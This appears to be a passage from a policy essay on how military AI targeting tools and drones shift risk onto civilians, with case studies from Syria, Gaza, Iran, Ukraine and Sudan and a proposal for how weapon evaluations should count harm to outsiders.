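In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance covered the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and the third, named only as Barakat, lost his right arm.

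Manson's book revealed Maven's role in this seven years later, and Shabibi presented it alongside what Barakat had told the American broadcaster NPR. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

If both accounts are right, AI probably changed the outcome. The raiders had reason to worry about an unknown vehicle, which might have carried fighters or a bomb, and detecting it early gave them more time to protect themselves. That detection also led to the deaths of two farm labourers. Without Maven, someone might have noticed the vehicle a minute later, or it might have driven past.

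The model correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody then misjudged who was inside. Software that lets soldiers see more also gives them more people to be unsure about, and the commander resolved his uncertainty in favour of his own troops.

Better detection can also reduce the risk to outsiders. According to Kraus, the same kind of software noticed a man hiding in bushes during another raid, and one member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. The claim is plausible, because a model that flagged a child in the courtyard before the crew fired could have stopped that strike if the people watching had believed the warning.

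### Long lists and high limits in Gaza

Early in the war that began in October 2023, Israeli officials said AI made their estimates of civilian harm more accurate and reduced targeting errors, Just Security reported that December. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine gave a very different account.

They named three systems. The Gospel recommended buildings to strike. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected fighters. Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, where the army often bombed him.

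The officers said the army began to rely on Lavender after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90% correct. After that, an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, often only to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

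The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Previously it had accepted none for low-ranking fighters.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and weigh the expected civilian harm in each case. Outsiders can't inspect the systems or the orders, so they can only weigh the accounts of six anonymous officers, who agreed on the main points, against the denials of an institution with a strong interest in denying them.

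Even if the officers were right, the software's errors could explain only a small part of the danger to civilians. In ten strikes on low-ranking men, a 10% error rate would put one wrong man on the list. Even if the software made no errors, the limit would permit the deaths of 150 to 200 people around the ten targets. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* likewise treats AI as one contributor among several, along with Israel's targeting practices and the level of civilian harm it was willing to accept.

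But the software made a high limit on civilian deaths per target far more dangerous. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said that it had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 a day. A limit of 15 deaths per target would allow up to 750 civilian deaths a year at the old rate and up to 1,500 a day at the new one. Actual deaths were well below that second ceiling. Still, commanders who can find targets this quickly need to lower the limit to keep the total danger constant, and the officers said that commanders raised it instead.

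Errors can also build up from one tool to the next. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studied these systems with Airwars, makes this point in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If one program identifies a man, a second locates his house and a third estimates how many people are inside, and each is right nine times in ten, all three will be right only 73% of the time. (This assumes that their errors are unrelated.)

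Whether Israeli soldiers became safer depends on what the army would otherwise have done about the low-ranking fighters. Killing a fighter at home prevents him from attacking soldiers later, and Levy thought the bombing before the invasion was partly meant to protect the troops who would follow. If soldiers would otherwise have had to fight him in the street, bombing his house moved their danger onto his family and neighbours. If the army would otherwise have ignored him, as the officers suggest it often did in the past, it was attacking someone it had not previously thought important enough to justify killing civilians. Both probably happened, but the published evidence does not show in what proportion.

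### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to CENTCOM figures in Vision of Humanity, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. The campaign in Somalia would need more than a century to reach 13,000 at its record 2025 pace.

Maven's share of this was large but is hard to measure. Senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes, but the news story he cites is from 20 March, before the campaign had reached that total.

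The Independent reported that the monitoring group HRANA had counted more than 1,200 civilian deaths by 10 March. By the following day the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel 3,400, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is about one civilian death for every seven targets, much lower than the rate in Somalia after Maven's arrival, which was one for every two strikes. The comparison is loose, since many of the Iranian targets were military installations and any count from the second week of a war will miss people. But in eleven days the two countries had killed more than twice as many civilians as Lewis's minimum for ten years of drone strikes in Pakistan.

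Faster targeting may have made American forces safer. A missile battery destroyed in the morning can't fire at a ship or a town in the afternoon, and American officials said that choosing new targets quickly kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. This would also protect civilians in countries within range of Iranian missiles. It is much less clear how much Maven contributed to any gain in safety, because cruise missiles let ships' crews attack from hundreds of kilometres away long before anyone used AI to pick targets.

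### The school at Minab

On the first morning, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to a UN fact-finding mission, the strike killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Other counts are above 170. Michigan Public (2026) reported within two weeks that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

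The school's site had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel army. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which summarised an American investigation, an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. That database still listed the site as a military facility, although the school had its own website with photographs of its pupils.

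EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the Minab site as a target for the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

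Some of those staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, but Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that CNN's sources instead blamed officials. The sources said these officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about it. The two accounts are compatible if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if different people saw them. If the same officers saw the alerts, it is hard to believe that they were relying on the software to warn them.

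Several officials have denied that AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, but had known about the Minab compound for years. The underlying error was human, and armies made the same kind of error before they had such software. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American planners, working from outdated maps and databases, had mistaken it for an arms agency. Even without Maven, a planner in 2026 could have selected the school as a target from the same faulty record.

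With Maven, planners could act on more old records in a day, but they spent less time on each. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. An analyst who spends a morning on a site may look at a recent photograph and wonder about the football pitch. AI therefore seems to have made such a mistake more likely without causing it. The Pentagon could test this by checking how many other out-of-date records its officers approved during the campaign, and whether officers who worked more slowly caught more of them.

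Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision to strike the school, and Bloomberg's account also describes a human decision. But Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control. An officer who approves a target can correct only what he has some reason to doubt, and nothing in the main record gave him a reason to doubt this target.

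The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school itself. This is compatible with the account of the outdated record, in which the planners chose the building but were wrong about what it was. The mission reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. The two attacks together killed at least 178 civilians, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

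Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible. DeCamp (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that the administration had still not admitted this in mid-October, and that senior officials intended to withhold the internal report until after the November elections. Until the report is public, most of what is known about Maven's role comes from anonymous sources describing an inquiry into their own institution.

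Similar software could have helped to save the school by comparing recent images with old records, which might have revealed the change of use. Lauren Spink of CIVIC told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). The existing system saved planners many hours, some of which they could have spent on checking.

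Checking the targets would have taken little time. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each of the 1,000 first-day targets with a recent photograph, the whole list would take 250 hours, or about three days for ten people. A missile launcher may move in that time, so there is sometimes a good reason to strike before anyone can check. But planners could have checked fixed sites, such as school buildings, before the war began without putting any Americans in danger. Minab therefore looks more like a failure to take a precaution than a case of risk transfer.

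## Evidence from short-range and autonomous drones in Ukraine and Sudan

Almost any armed force can now get drones, whereas few armies can fire thousands of missiles at targets that software helped find. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) reviewed six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation. They report that more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups have drones, and that drones are now the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of the conflicts. The six include the wars in Ukraine and Sudan, where UN monitors have tried to count the civilians killed by drones.

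### Pilots, robots and jammers

A short-range attack drone is usually a small four-rotor aircraft that carries a camera and an explosive charge and costs a few hundred dollars. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's picture and steers the drone into the target from several kilometres away. Without such drones, an army might have to send infantry across open ground to destroy a machine-gun post, or send an observer forward to direct artillery at it. A drone pilot can find and hit the post while sheltering in a cellar.

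Ground robots, which are small tracked or wheeled vehicles mostly under remote control, take over other dangerous work. Armies use them to carry ammunition and water to forward positions, lay mines and bring back the wounded, along roads where an enemy drone might well kill a driver. A robot that takes water to a trench makes soldiers safer without endangering anyone who lives nearby.

Drone pilots are safer than infantry but much less safe than an American crew flying drones from another continent, because the enemy can trace their radio signals and attack the cellar they work in. Both armies in Ukraine also fly the same kinds of drone, so each has created a new danger for the other's soldiers, much as heavy cars protect their owners but endanger everyone else on the road. Either army would probably lose more soldiers if it alone gave up drones, but the two armies together may have lost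 as many soldiers as they would have in a war without drones, or more.

Jammers flood a drone's radio link with noise, so the pilot loses the picture or the controls. Hills and buildings can also block the link when the drone is close to the ground. Some drones instead unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which jammers cannot affect and which lets the pilot watch until impact. Others use machine vision, so that an onboard computer can steer the drone into a target the pilot chose while the picture was still clear. If a child steps into the road after the link to one of these machine-vision drones has failed, nobody can turn it away.

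A fully autonomous drone needs no link to a pilot at any stage, so no person sees the target before the drone strikes. It can fly where a cable would snag or run out. But an army that chooses autonomy over cable to avoid jamming also gives up the pilot's chance to stop the attack, which increases the risk to people near the target.

### Casualties on each side of the front in Ukraine

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts only the casualties it can verify. The annual figures below come from the mission's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), and the October 2026 figures come from its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026).

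| Short-range drones | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Killed and injured per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 146 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 322 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 448 |

Short-range drones killed 395 civilians in the first 38 months of the full-scale invasion and more than that in 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). They are still not the main danger to Ukrainian civilians as a whole. In October 2026 they caused 19% of civilian casualties, about the same share as glide bombs, which crewed aircraft release from well behind the front. Long-range missiles and drones caused 55%. The UN mission doesn't separate missiles from long-range drones in that total, so its figures don't show whether drones of all kinds caused most of the casualties.

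Of the people the mission recorded as killed or injured by short-range drones up to April 2025, 89% were in territory under Ukrainian control, where Russian forces had attacked them. The rest were in territory that Russia occupies. In January 2025 alone, the share in Ukrainian-controlled territory was 95%, according to UN Geneva (2025). In Horlivka, a city under Russian occupation, a short-range drone killed a mother on 6 December 2025 and wounded her two grown-up children.

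The true split is probably more even than these percentages, because the monitors cannot enter occupied territory. In October 2026 they verified 12 civilian deaths there from all weapons, or 3% of the total, while Russian authorities announced at least 90. If all 90 were civilians and died as the authorities said, about a fifth of the civilians killed in Ukraine that month died in occupied areas. Russia would still have caused most of the harm, but Ukrainian attacks would account for a good deal more of it than in the verified figures.

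Casualty counts also miss the harm to people who had to leave, since an empty village has no new civilian casualties. Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, said that short-range drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable". Many of those who stay are old, and people aged 60 or over made up more than 45% of the civilians killed near the front in 2025, compared with a quarter of the country's population.

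### Markets and power stations in Sudan

In Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, drones are the main cause of civilian deaths. allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026) gives the UN Human Rights Office's confirmed figures.

| 2026 | Civilians killed | Killed by drones | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
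| January to June | 1,390 | about 1,110 | 80% |
| July to October | 840 | about 520 | 62% |
| Total | 2,230 | about 1,630 | 73% |

The danger persisted despite the falling share. The UN documented at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October and attributed the strikes to both sides (allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026)).

The growing number of drone attacks in Sudan explains only part of the rise in deaths. *Drone strikes kill over 1,000 civilians in Sudan* (Magdy, 2026) cites figures from ACLED, an American group that tracks wars. Drone attacks rose by 81% between 2024 and 2025, while deaths from them rose by 600%, to at least 2,670. The average attack therefore killed nearly four times as many people in 2025 as in 2024, whereas in Somalia after 2017 most of the extra civilian deaths came from the growing number of strikes. ACLED's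 figures include fighters, so part of the rise in Sudan could come from larger drones hitting troops. Strikes on civilian targets may explain another part. By the UN's count, drones struck markets at least 39 times in the first half of 2026, civilian vehicles 20 times, fuel tankers or depots 17 times and health facilities 16 times.

The two sides in Sudan differ in what they would have done without drones. The army had already bombed towns from crewed aircraft, so some of its drone strikes should be compared with bombing raids. The Rapid Support Forces had no comparable air force. The UN attributed to them 29 drone strikes on power and fuel sites in 11 states between 20 October and 4 November 2026. They could not have raided so many distant places on foot or by truck in just over two weeks, so most of these attacks would not have happened without drones. The resulting blackouts interrupted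 dialysis, surgery and the supply of clean water for people far from any fighting, and deaths from these causes are unlikely to be counted as drone deaths.

For the Rapid Support Forces, then, drones mainly made more attacks possible. When a drone hit a power station that no fighter was going to attack, it probably made few of their fighters safer.

### What the pilot knew

On 25 December 2025, a short-range drone hit a car that volunteers were using to evacuate people in Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine. The attack killed one aid worker and injured two others. Its classification depends on what the pilot knew, which the UN's brief account doesn't establish.

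If the pilot recognised the volunteers and struck anyway, he attacked civilians deliberately. That isn't risk transfer, because killing an aid worker made no soldier on his side safer. The proportionality test doesn't apply either, because it covers only attacks on lawful targets.

He may instead have mistaken the car for a military vehicle. Soldiers near the front also travel in ordinary cars and vans, the picture from a small drone can be poor, and its battery lasts minutes rather than the hours that the crews over Kabul had. Better cameras would help prevent such mistakes, as would an order to turn away when in doubt. By turning away, the force would usually lose only the chance to hit a target, and sometimes the drone as well.

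Risk transfer would involve a different choice. Suppose a commander believes that seven of every ten vans on a road carry enemy soldiers who will attack his infantry, and that the other three carry families. He could tell his pilots to strike only vans they have identified as carrying soldiers, and accept that some soldiers will get through. If he instead orders them to strike every van, he shifts danger from his infantry to the families, even though no pilot wants to kill a family.

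The evidence does not show how many casualties fall into each of these groups, but accident is unlikely to explain all of them. UN monitors raised concerns about possible violations of the law partly because many of the drones gave their pilots a live picture. In occupied territory, drones hit buses and clearly marked ambulances. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN signals major rise in Ukraine-Russia war civilian deaths, injuries*. Accident is an even less likely explanation in Sudan, where attackers struck some civilian sites repeatedly. McAvoy and colleagues conclude from their study of six conflicts that the civilian population is the object of attack in many cases.

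The best evidence about a single incident would be the drone's video, if the pilot's unit saved it. It would show whether the markings on an ambulance were legible and how long the pilot had to read them. Neither army has much reason to publish the video unless it clears the pilot.

### What the pilot's safety makes possible

The attacker's safety may help explain even a deliberate attack. Suppose a soldier had to come within rifle range to fire at the volunteers' car, with a 5% chance of dying. An army that did this routinely would lose about one soldier in every 20 attacks and gain nothing on the battlefield, so even a commander who cared nothing for the volunteers would have a reason to forbid it. He has less reason to forbid a drone attack, which costs him only a few hundred dollars.

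But artillery crews have shelled towns from a safe distance for more than a century, so the operator's safety can't be the whole explanation. A gunner who can't see the road can't follow one car along it. The new drones give a pilot in a cellar the view that used to require a soldier on the spot, and they are cheap enough to use against one person. That view makes it easier to hunt civilians, but also easier for a careful pilot to recognise the volunteers and spare them. The pilot's safety does not determine which he will do.

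During a local ceasefire around Oleshky, in the Kherson region, in October 2026, the UN mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in the region, although mines continued to cause them. Drone pilots presumably had the same drones and were, if anything, safer than before, but the attacks stopped, and so did the casualties they caused. The mission says only that the ceasefire may partly explain the region's lower toll for the month, and a short pause is weak evidence about a long war. Still, it fits the view that pilots' safety removes one obstacle to attacking civilians and that orders and discipline matter more.

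So a policy aimed only at risk transfer would miss much of this harm. Requiring pilots to accept more danger might discourage some attacks, but if a force wants to hit a market, prosecuting those who order such attacks or cutting off the supply of drones from abroad addresses the cause more directly.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In remote attacks, a pilot at least had a chance to recognise a civilian. In two well-known cases, machines seem to have chosen the final target without a pilot.

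*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first deadly attack by autonomous drones, about two years earlier. Ten drones came down on a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. People had chosen the area, and the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of what was inside the area.

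If that description is accurate, only the choice of field protected civilians. The fighting had largely emptied the area around Bakhmut, so a field there may have been a safe choice. Over an inhabited village, the same drones would have endangered civilians unless the software could tell a farmer from a soldier, and Kokhanovskyy's remark gives little reason to think it could. He was also describing a product of his own industry, so he may have exaggerated how reliably it works.

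The Bakhmut attack probably spared Ukrainian soldiers some danger, since nobody had to approach the field or keep a radio link open. No civilian is known to have been harmed as a result. Judging by the known results, the attack shows that autonomy need not shift risk onto outsiders if the people who launch the weapon choose an area with no outsiders in it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

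A drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its computer, an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read its contents. According to Meduza, it held images of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course, and code that the experts said showed which kinds of object it should recognise and attack. They think the drone was heading for a station's propane tanks.

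The New York Times article did not cover the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed the module in each. Ukraine had found drones of the same design before the attack, and it believes Russia had been testing them over the city since May. The fatal drone therefore probably worked as the experts say.

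The drone seems to have failed at flying rather than at recognising its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and exploded before reaching the target, scattering fragments. The attack killed Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and died in hospital. Better software would not necessarily have saved them. A drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people, because it would have blown up propane tanks at a city petrol station with people sheltering nearby.

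Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. He is right that this makes prosecution harder, because international criminal law requires intent. The moral case seems less puzzling, because whoever programmed the drone to attack a petrol station in a city could expect people to be there, and sent a weapon that nobody could call back.

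This probably doesn't count as risk transfer. A Russian pilot steering an ordinary drone into Zaporizhzhia would have been almost as safe, except that Ukrainians might have traced the signal. Autonomy mainly helped the drones get past jamming, so that more would arrive. The people at the petrol station bore additional risk to help the mission succeed, and hardly at all to protect the people who launched it. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, and Meduza reported in August that those attacks had caused no known deaths.

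### Whether civilians have gained

Ukrainian units have used ground robots to bring out wounded soldiers, and occasionally civilians, from places ambulances couldn't reach. The UN's figures cover only civilians, so they don't measure how many soldiers the machines have saved. The rescues of civilians may partly offset harm that other drones caused. Bell said short-range drones had made it too dangerous in some communities to evacuate people or give them emergency medical care.

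A stronger argument is that small drones may replace more destructive weapons. If an army sent a drone with a small charge after one vehicle where it would once have shelled the street, people nearby would be safer. By contrast, on 2 November 2026 several bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, where civilians had gathered for aid. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to the UN mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). They may not all have been civilians, but the attack killed more people than the 68 civilians whom short-range drones killed in all of October.

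The mission's annual figures permit a rough test.

| Civilians killed and injured in Ukraine | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range drones | 1,754 | 3,865 | +2,111 |
| Long-range missiles and drones | 3,100 | 5,125 | +2,025 |
| All other weapons | 6,372 | 5,666 | −706 |

Casualties from everything else, including artillery and glide bombs, fell by 11%. Drones may have caused this drop by replacing some shelling, although people also left the villages within artillery range. Even if drones caused the entire drop, the increase in casualties from short-range drones alone was three times as large.

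The mission doesn't count flights, so each drone may have become less dangerous to civilians. If the two armies flew three times as many short-range drones in 2025 as in 2024, harm per flight fell by more than a quarter while total harm more than doubled, which would be the expanded outcome.

Where civilian casualties have clearly fallen, it has usually been because people stopped attacking. Explosive weapons killed 22,600 civilians worldwide in 2025, down 21% from the year before. Humanity & Inclusion's *Explosive Weapons Killed More Than 22,600 Civilians in 2025, New Report Finds* (2026) attributes almost all of the decline to the ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon. In the occupied parts of Ukraine, the UN verified fewer civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier (UN News, 2026), but its monitors have so little access there that they may simply have been able to confirm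 fewer.

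## How safety evaluations should count displaced risk

UN monitors and groups such as Airwars count civilian deaths after an attack. An army deciding whether to adopt a weapon has to estimate the harm beforehand, and so does a company that sells the army an AI model. Their evaluations can detect displaced risk only if they cover harm to outsiders, how often the army will use the system, and what happens once it is in service. None of the main checks that armies and developers now carry out covers all three.

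### What existing checks count

Additional Protocol I requires its member states to review each new weapon and determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but carries out similar reviews under its own rules. Among other things, the reviewing lawyers ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military target and limit its effects. These reviews protect outsiders from weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. But a guided missile passes review whether an army fires ten a year or ten thousand, because each one could be fired lawfully, and lawyers normally review it again only if someone modifies it.

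For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon adds a review under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve the weapon and verify that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", which would include the people sheltering near a petrol station. Three must approve it again before forces receive it.

Under the directive, however, the officials are to account for these risks only in a way that is "consistent with commander and operator intent". The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", and harm to bystanders counts as unintended only if it goes beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Suppose a commander lawfully accepts three more civilian deaths to save five soldiers. The weapon has done what he intended, so the three deaths do not count as a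 failure under the directive. The directive therefore covers displaced risk from malfunctions and mistakes much better than deliberate risk transfer. If a government loosens its rules of engagement, some deaths that would have counted as failures no longer do, even though the weapon has not changed.

Pentagon officials must confirm that, after a weapon is deployed, someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. The weapon also needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. But a tenfold rise in the number of attacks does not by itself require a new review.

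Many systems never go to senior officials for review. A weapon is exempt as "semi-autonomous" if an operator selects its targets, even if software found and ranked the candidates. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. Maven therefore avoids senior review as long as people choose the targets, whether the Pentagon classifies it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon or as separate software. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, but only if they attack equipment. An autonomous weapon that attacked people to protect an uncrewed vehicle would still need approval, unless the deputy secretary of defence waived the review for urgent military need.

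Civilian-harm assessments count outsiders directly, but they examine one attack at a time and rarely examine the tool that helped plan it. After the strike that killed a student in al-Qaim, CENTCOM could not tell journalists whether AI had helped choose the target. Without that information, nobody can add up the harm associated with a system and reconsider its approval on that basis. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's resources for preventing and investigating civilian harm have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although the policies formally remain in force.

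AI developers test their models before release, mostly for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers do consider outsiders in these tests, since outsiders would be the victims. But the tests measure what a user could do with the model, and have little to do with how many strikes an army will plan with it. Developers' usage policies forbid some applications outright, but Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance did not prevent its model from suggesting targets in Iran. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring the Pentagon's vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). That would leave a developer little say over how often or how carefully an army uses its models.

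| Check | Harm to outsiders | Number of uses | Later review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal review of a weapon | Considered, but not as an expected number of deaths | Not counted | If someone modifies the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 | Counted if it exceeds what the rules and the commander allow | Not counted | Yes, for failures and major changes |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Counted for each attack | Not counted | Takes place after the attack, but does not reopen approval of the tool |
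| Developer's tests and policies | Considered, mainly for misuse | Not counted for military use | Depends on what the developer can see of its customer's work |

### Four ways of counting

Even an evaluator with good forecasts has to decide what result is acceptable. The hypothetical army whose 100 operations a year killed 5 soldiers and 20 civilians illustrates the choice. Its new system removes all danger to soldiers. The number of civilian deaths then depends on whether the army keeps the gain, shares it, expands its operations or transfers risk. The weighted sum in the table counts each civilian death as two soldiers' deaths, so the total before the new system was 5 + 2 × 20 = 45.

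| The system passes if | Kept | Shared | Expanded | Transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian deaths per operation stay at or below 0.20 | passes (0.20) | passes (0.10) | passes (0.15) | fails (0.23) |
| Total deaths stay at or below 25 | passes (20) | passes (10) | fails (45) | passes (23) |
| The weighted sum stays at or below 45 | passes (40) | passes (20) | fails (90) | fails (46) |
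| Civilian deaths stay at or below 20 | passes (20) | passes (10) | fails (45) | fails (23) |

Harm per operation is the easiest to measure, because testers don't need to know how long a war will last. Using it also avoids penalizing a tool for the size of the war. An army facing a larger invasion will carry out more attacks, and it would be odd to reject a more careful weapon for that reason. But a tool would pass under this measure even in the expanded case, where civilian deaths more than double.

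Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of 2026 includes a test of this kind. Her office says the bill ensures that a human is involved in lethal strikes by autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the defence secretary could waive this requirement in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than a human's for similar work. An early version of Maven would have failed this test because it was less accurate than human analysts, and it identified tanks correctly only 30% of the time in snow. A weapon with the same error rate as humans could pass and still make three times as many errors a year if the army used it three times as often. An error rate also omits deaths that involve no error. If an army correctly identifies a fighter and bombs him at home, killing his family, the test would count the strike as a success.

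Counting total deaths corrects for the number of operations and treats everyone's life as equal. Many people would also choose this rule if they did not know whether they would be a soldier or a civilian. But it lets an army protect its soldiers in ways that kill other people, as long as fewer of those people die than soldiers are saved, as in the transferred case.

A *weighted sum* can give outsiders extra protection by multiplying their deaths by a weight:

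weighted harm = operators' deaths + w × outsiders' deaths

If w is 1, the rule counts total deaths. For a change that saves operators but kills additional outsiders, the sum falls only if Luban's risk transfer ratio is below 1 ÷ w. The transferred case has a ratio of 3 ÷ 5, so it passes if w is below about 1.67. The expanded case passes only if w is below 0.2, which would mean valuing one soldier's life above five civilians' lives.

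To use the formula, the evaluator must state how much each group counts. McMahan and Luban both give reasons for setting the weight on civilians above 1, but neither gives a figure, and a small change in the weight can change the verdict. The transferred case passes with a weight of 1.5 and fails with 2. Experts are unlikely to agree on the number, and an army that chose the weight after seeing the forecast could usually get the verdict it wanted.

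The last rule requires that outsiders end up no worse off. The people under the drones did not agree to the system and may gain nothing from it, so it seems fair that they should not bear added risk. The rule also requires no weights. Of the four rules, it is the only one that always rejects a system that raises total civilian deaths.

The rule depends on the baseline, so an army that has been killing 200 civilians a year could go on killing 200 and still pass. The kept case passes too, even if a few more hours of watching would have saved ten people at no risk to any soldier. An evaluator therefore also has to check whether the army has neglected a feasible precaution. The total can also hide a shift in risk from one group of outsiders to another. If the army stops striking one province and begins striking another, civilian deaths may stay at 20, but people in the second province are much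 worse off. Applying the rule to every individual would forbid almost any change in how an army fights, so the practical choice is to apply it to districts or other groups and publish the figures for each.

A more basic objection is that the rule can forbid a change that saves lives overall. It rules out the transferred case even though two fewer people die. It would also rule out a system that saved a hundred soldiers but led to one more civilian death, and that would be very hard to defend to the soldiers' families.

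Evaluators can partly address this by counting the civilians whom the attacks protect. If the extra operations in the expanded case save more civilians than they kill, outsiders as a group are better off and the system passes. Evaluators would need evidence of lives saved that is as strong as the evidence they require for harm. For example, if an army requires two sources to confirm that it killed a child, it should not be credited with 40 rescues based only on a general's word.

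Counting protected civilians does not help when the benefit goes only to soldiers, so the rule works better as a default than as a prohibition. A system that left outsiders worse off would fail the evaluation unless a named official justified it in writing, stating how many soldiers it would save, how many outsiders it would kill and why no safer method would do. That case should be easy to make for the hundred soldiers and much harder for the five. Governments that want an exception could grant themselves one, but they would at least have to put the trade-off in writing, which no existing check requires.

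### What an evaluation would have to state

Under any of these rules, the evaluator needs separate figures for operators and outsiders, because a single total can't show who gained. The evaluator also needs a separate figure for allied troops, since a strike may be meant to protect them, as the bomb in Mosul was.

The evaluation also has to state its baseline and the rules of use it assumes. A forecast that assumes drone crews watch each house for two hours doesn't apply if they fire after five minutes. The evaluation should estimate both the number of uses and the harm per use, with a range for each. The evaluator should also say in advance which field results would require reconsidering the conclusion, because once bad results come in, the people who approved the system will have a reason to explain them away.

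The following entry is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. It covers one year's use of software that finds targets for drone crews in one region.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
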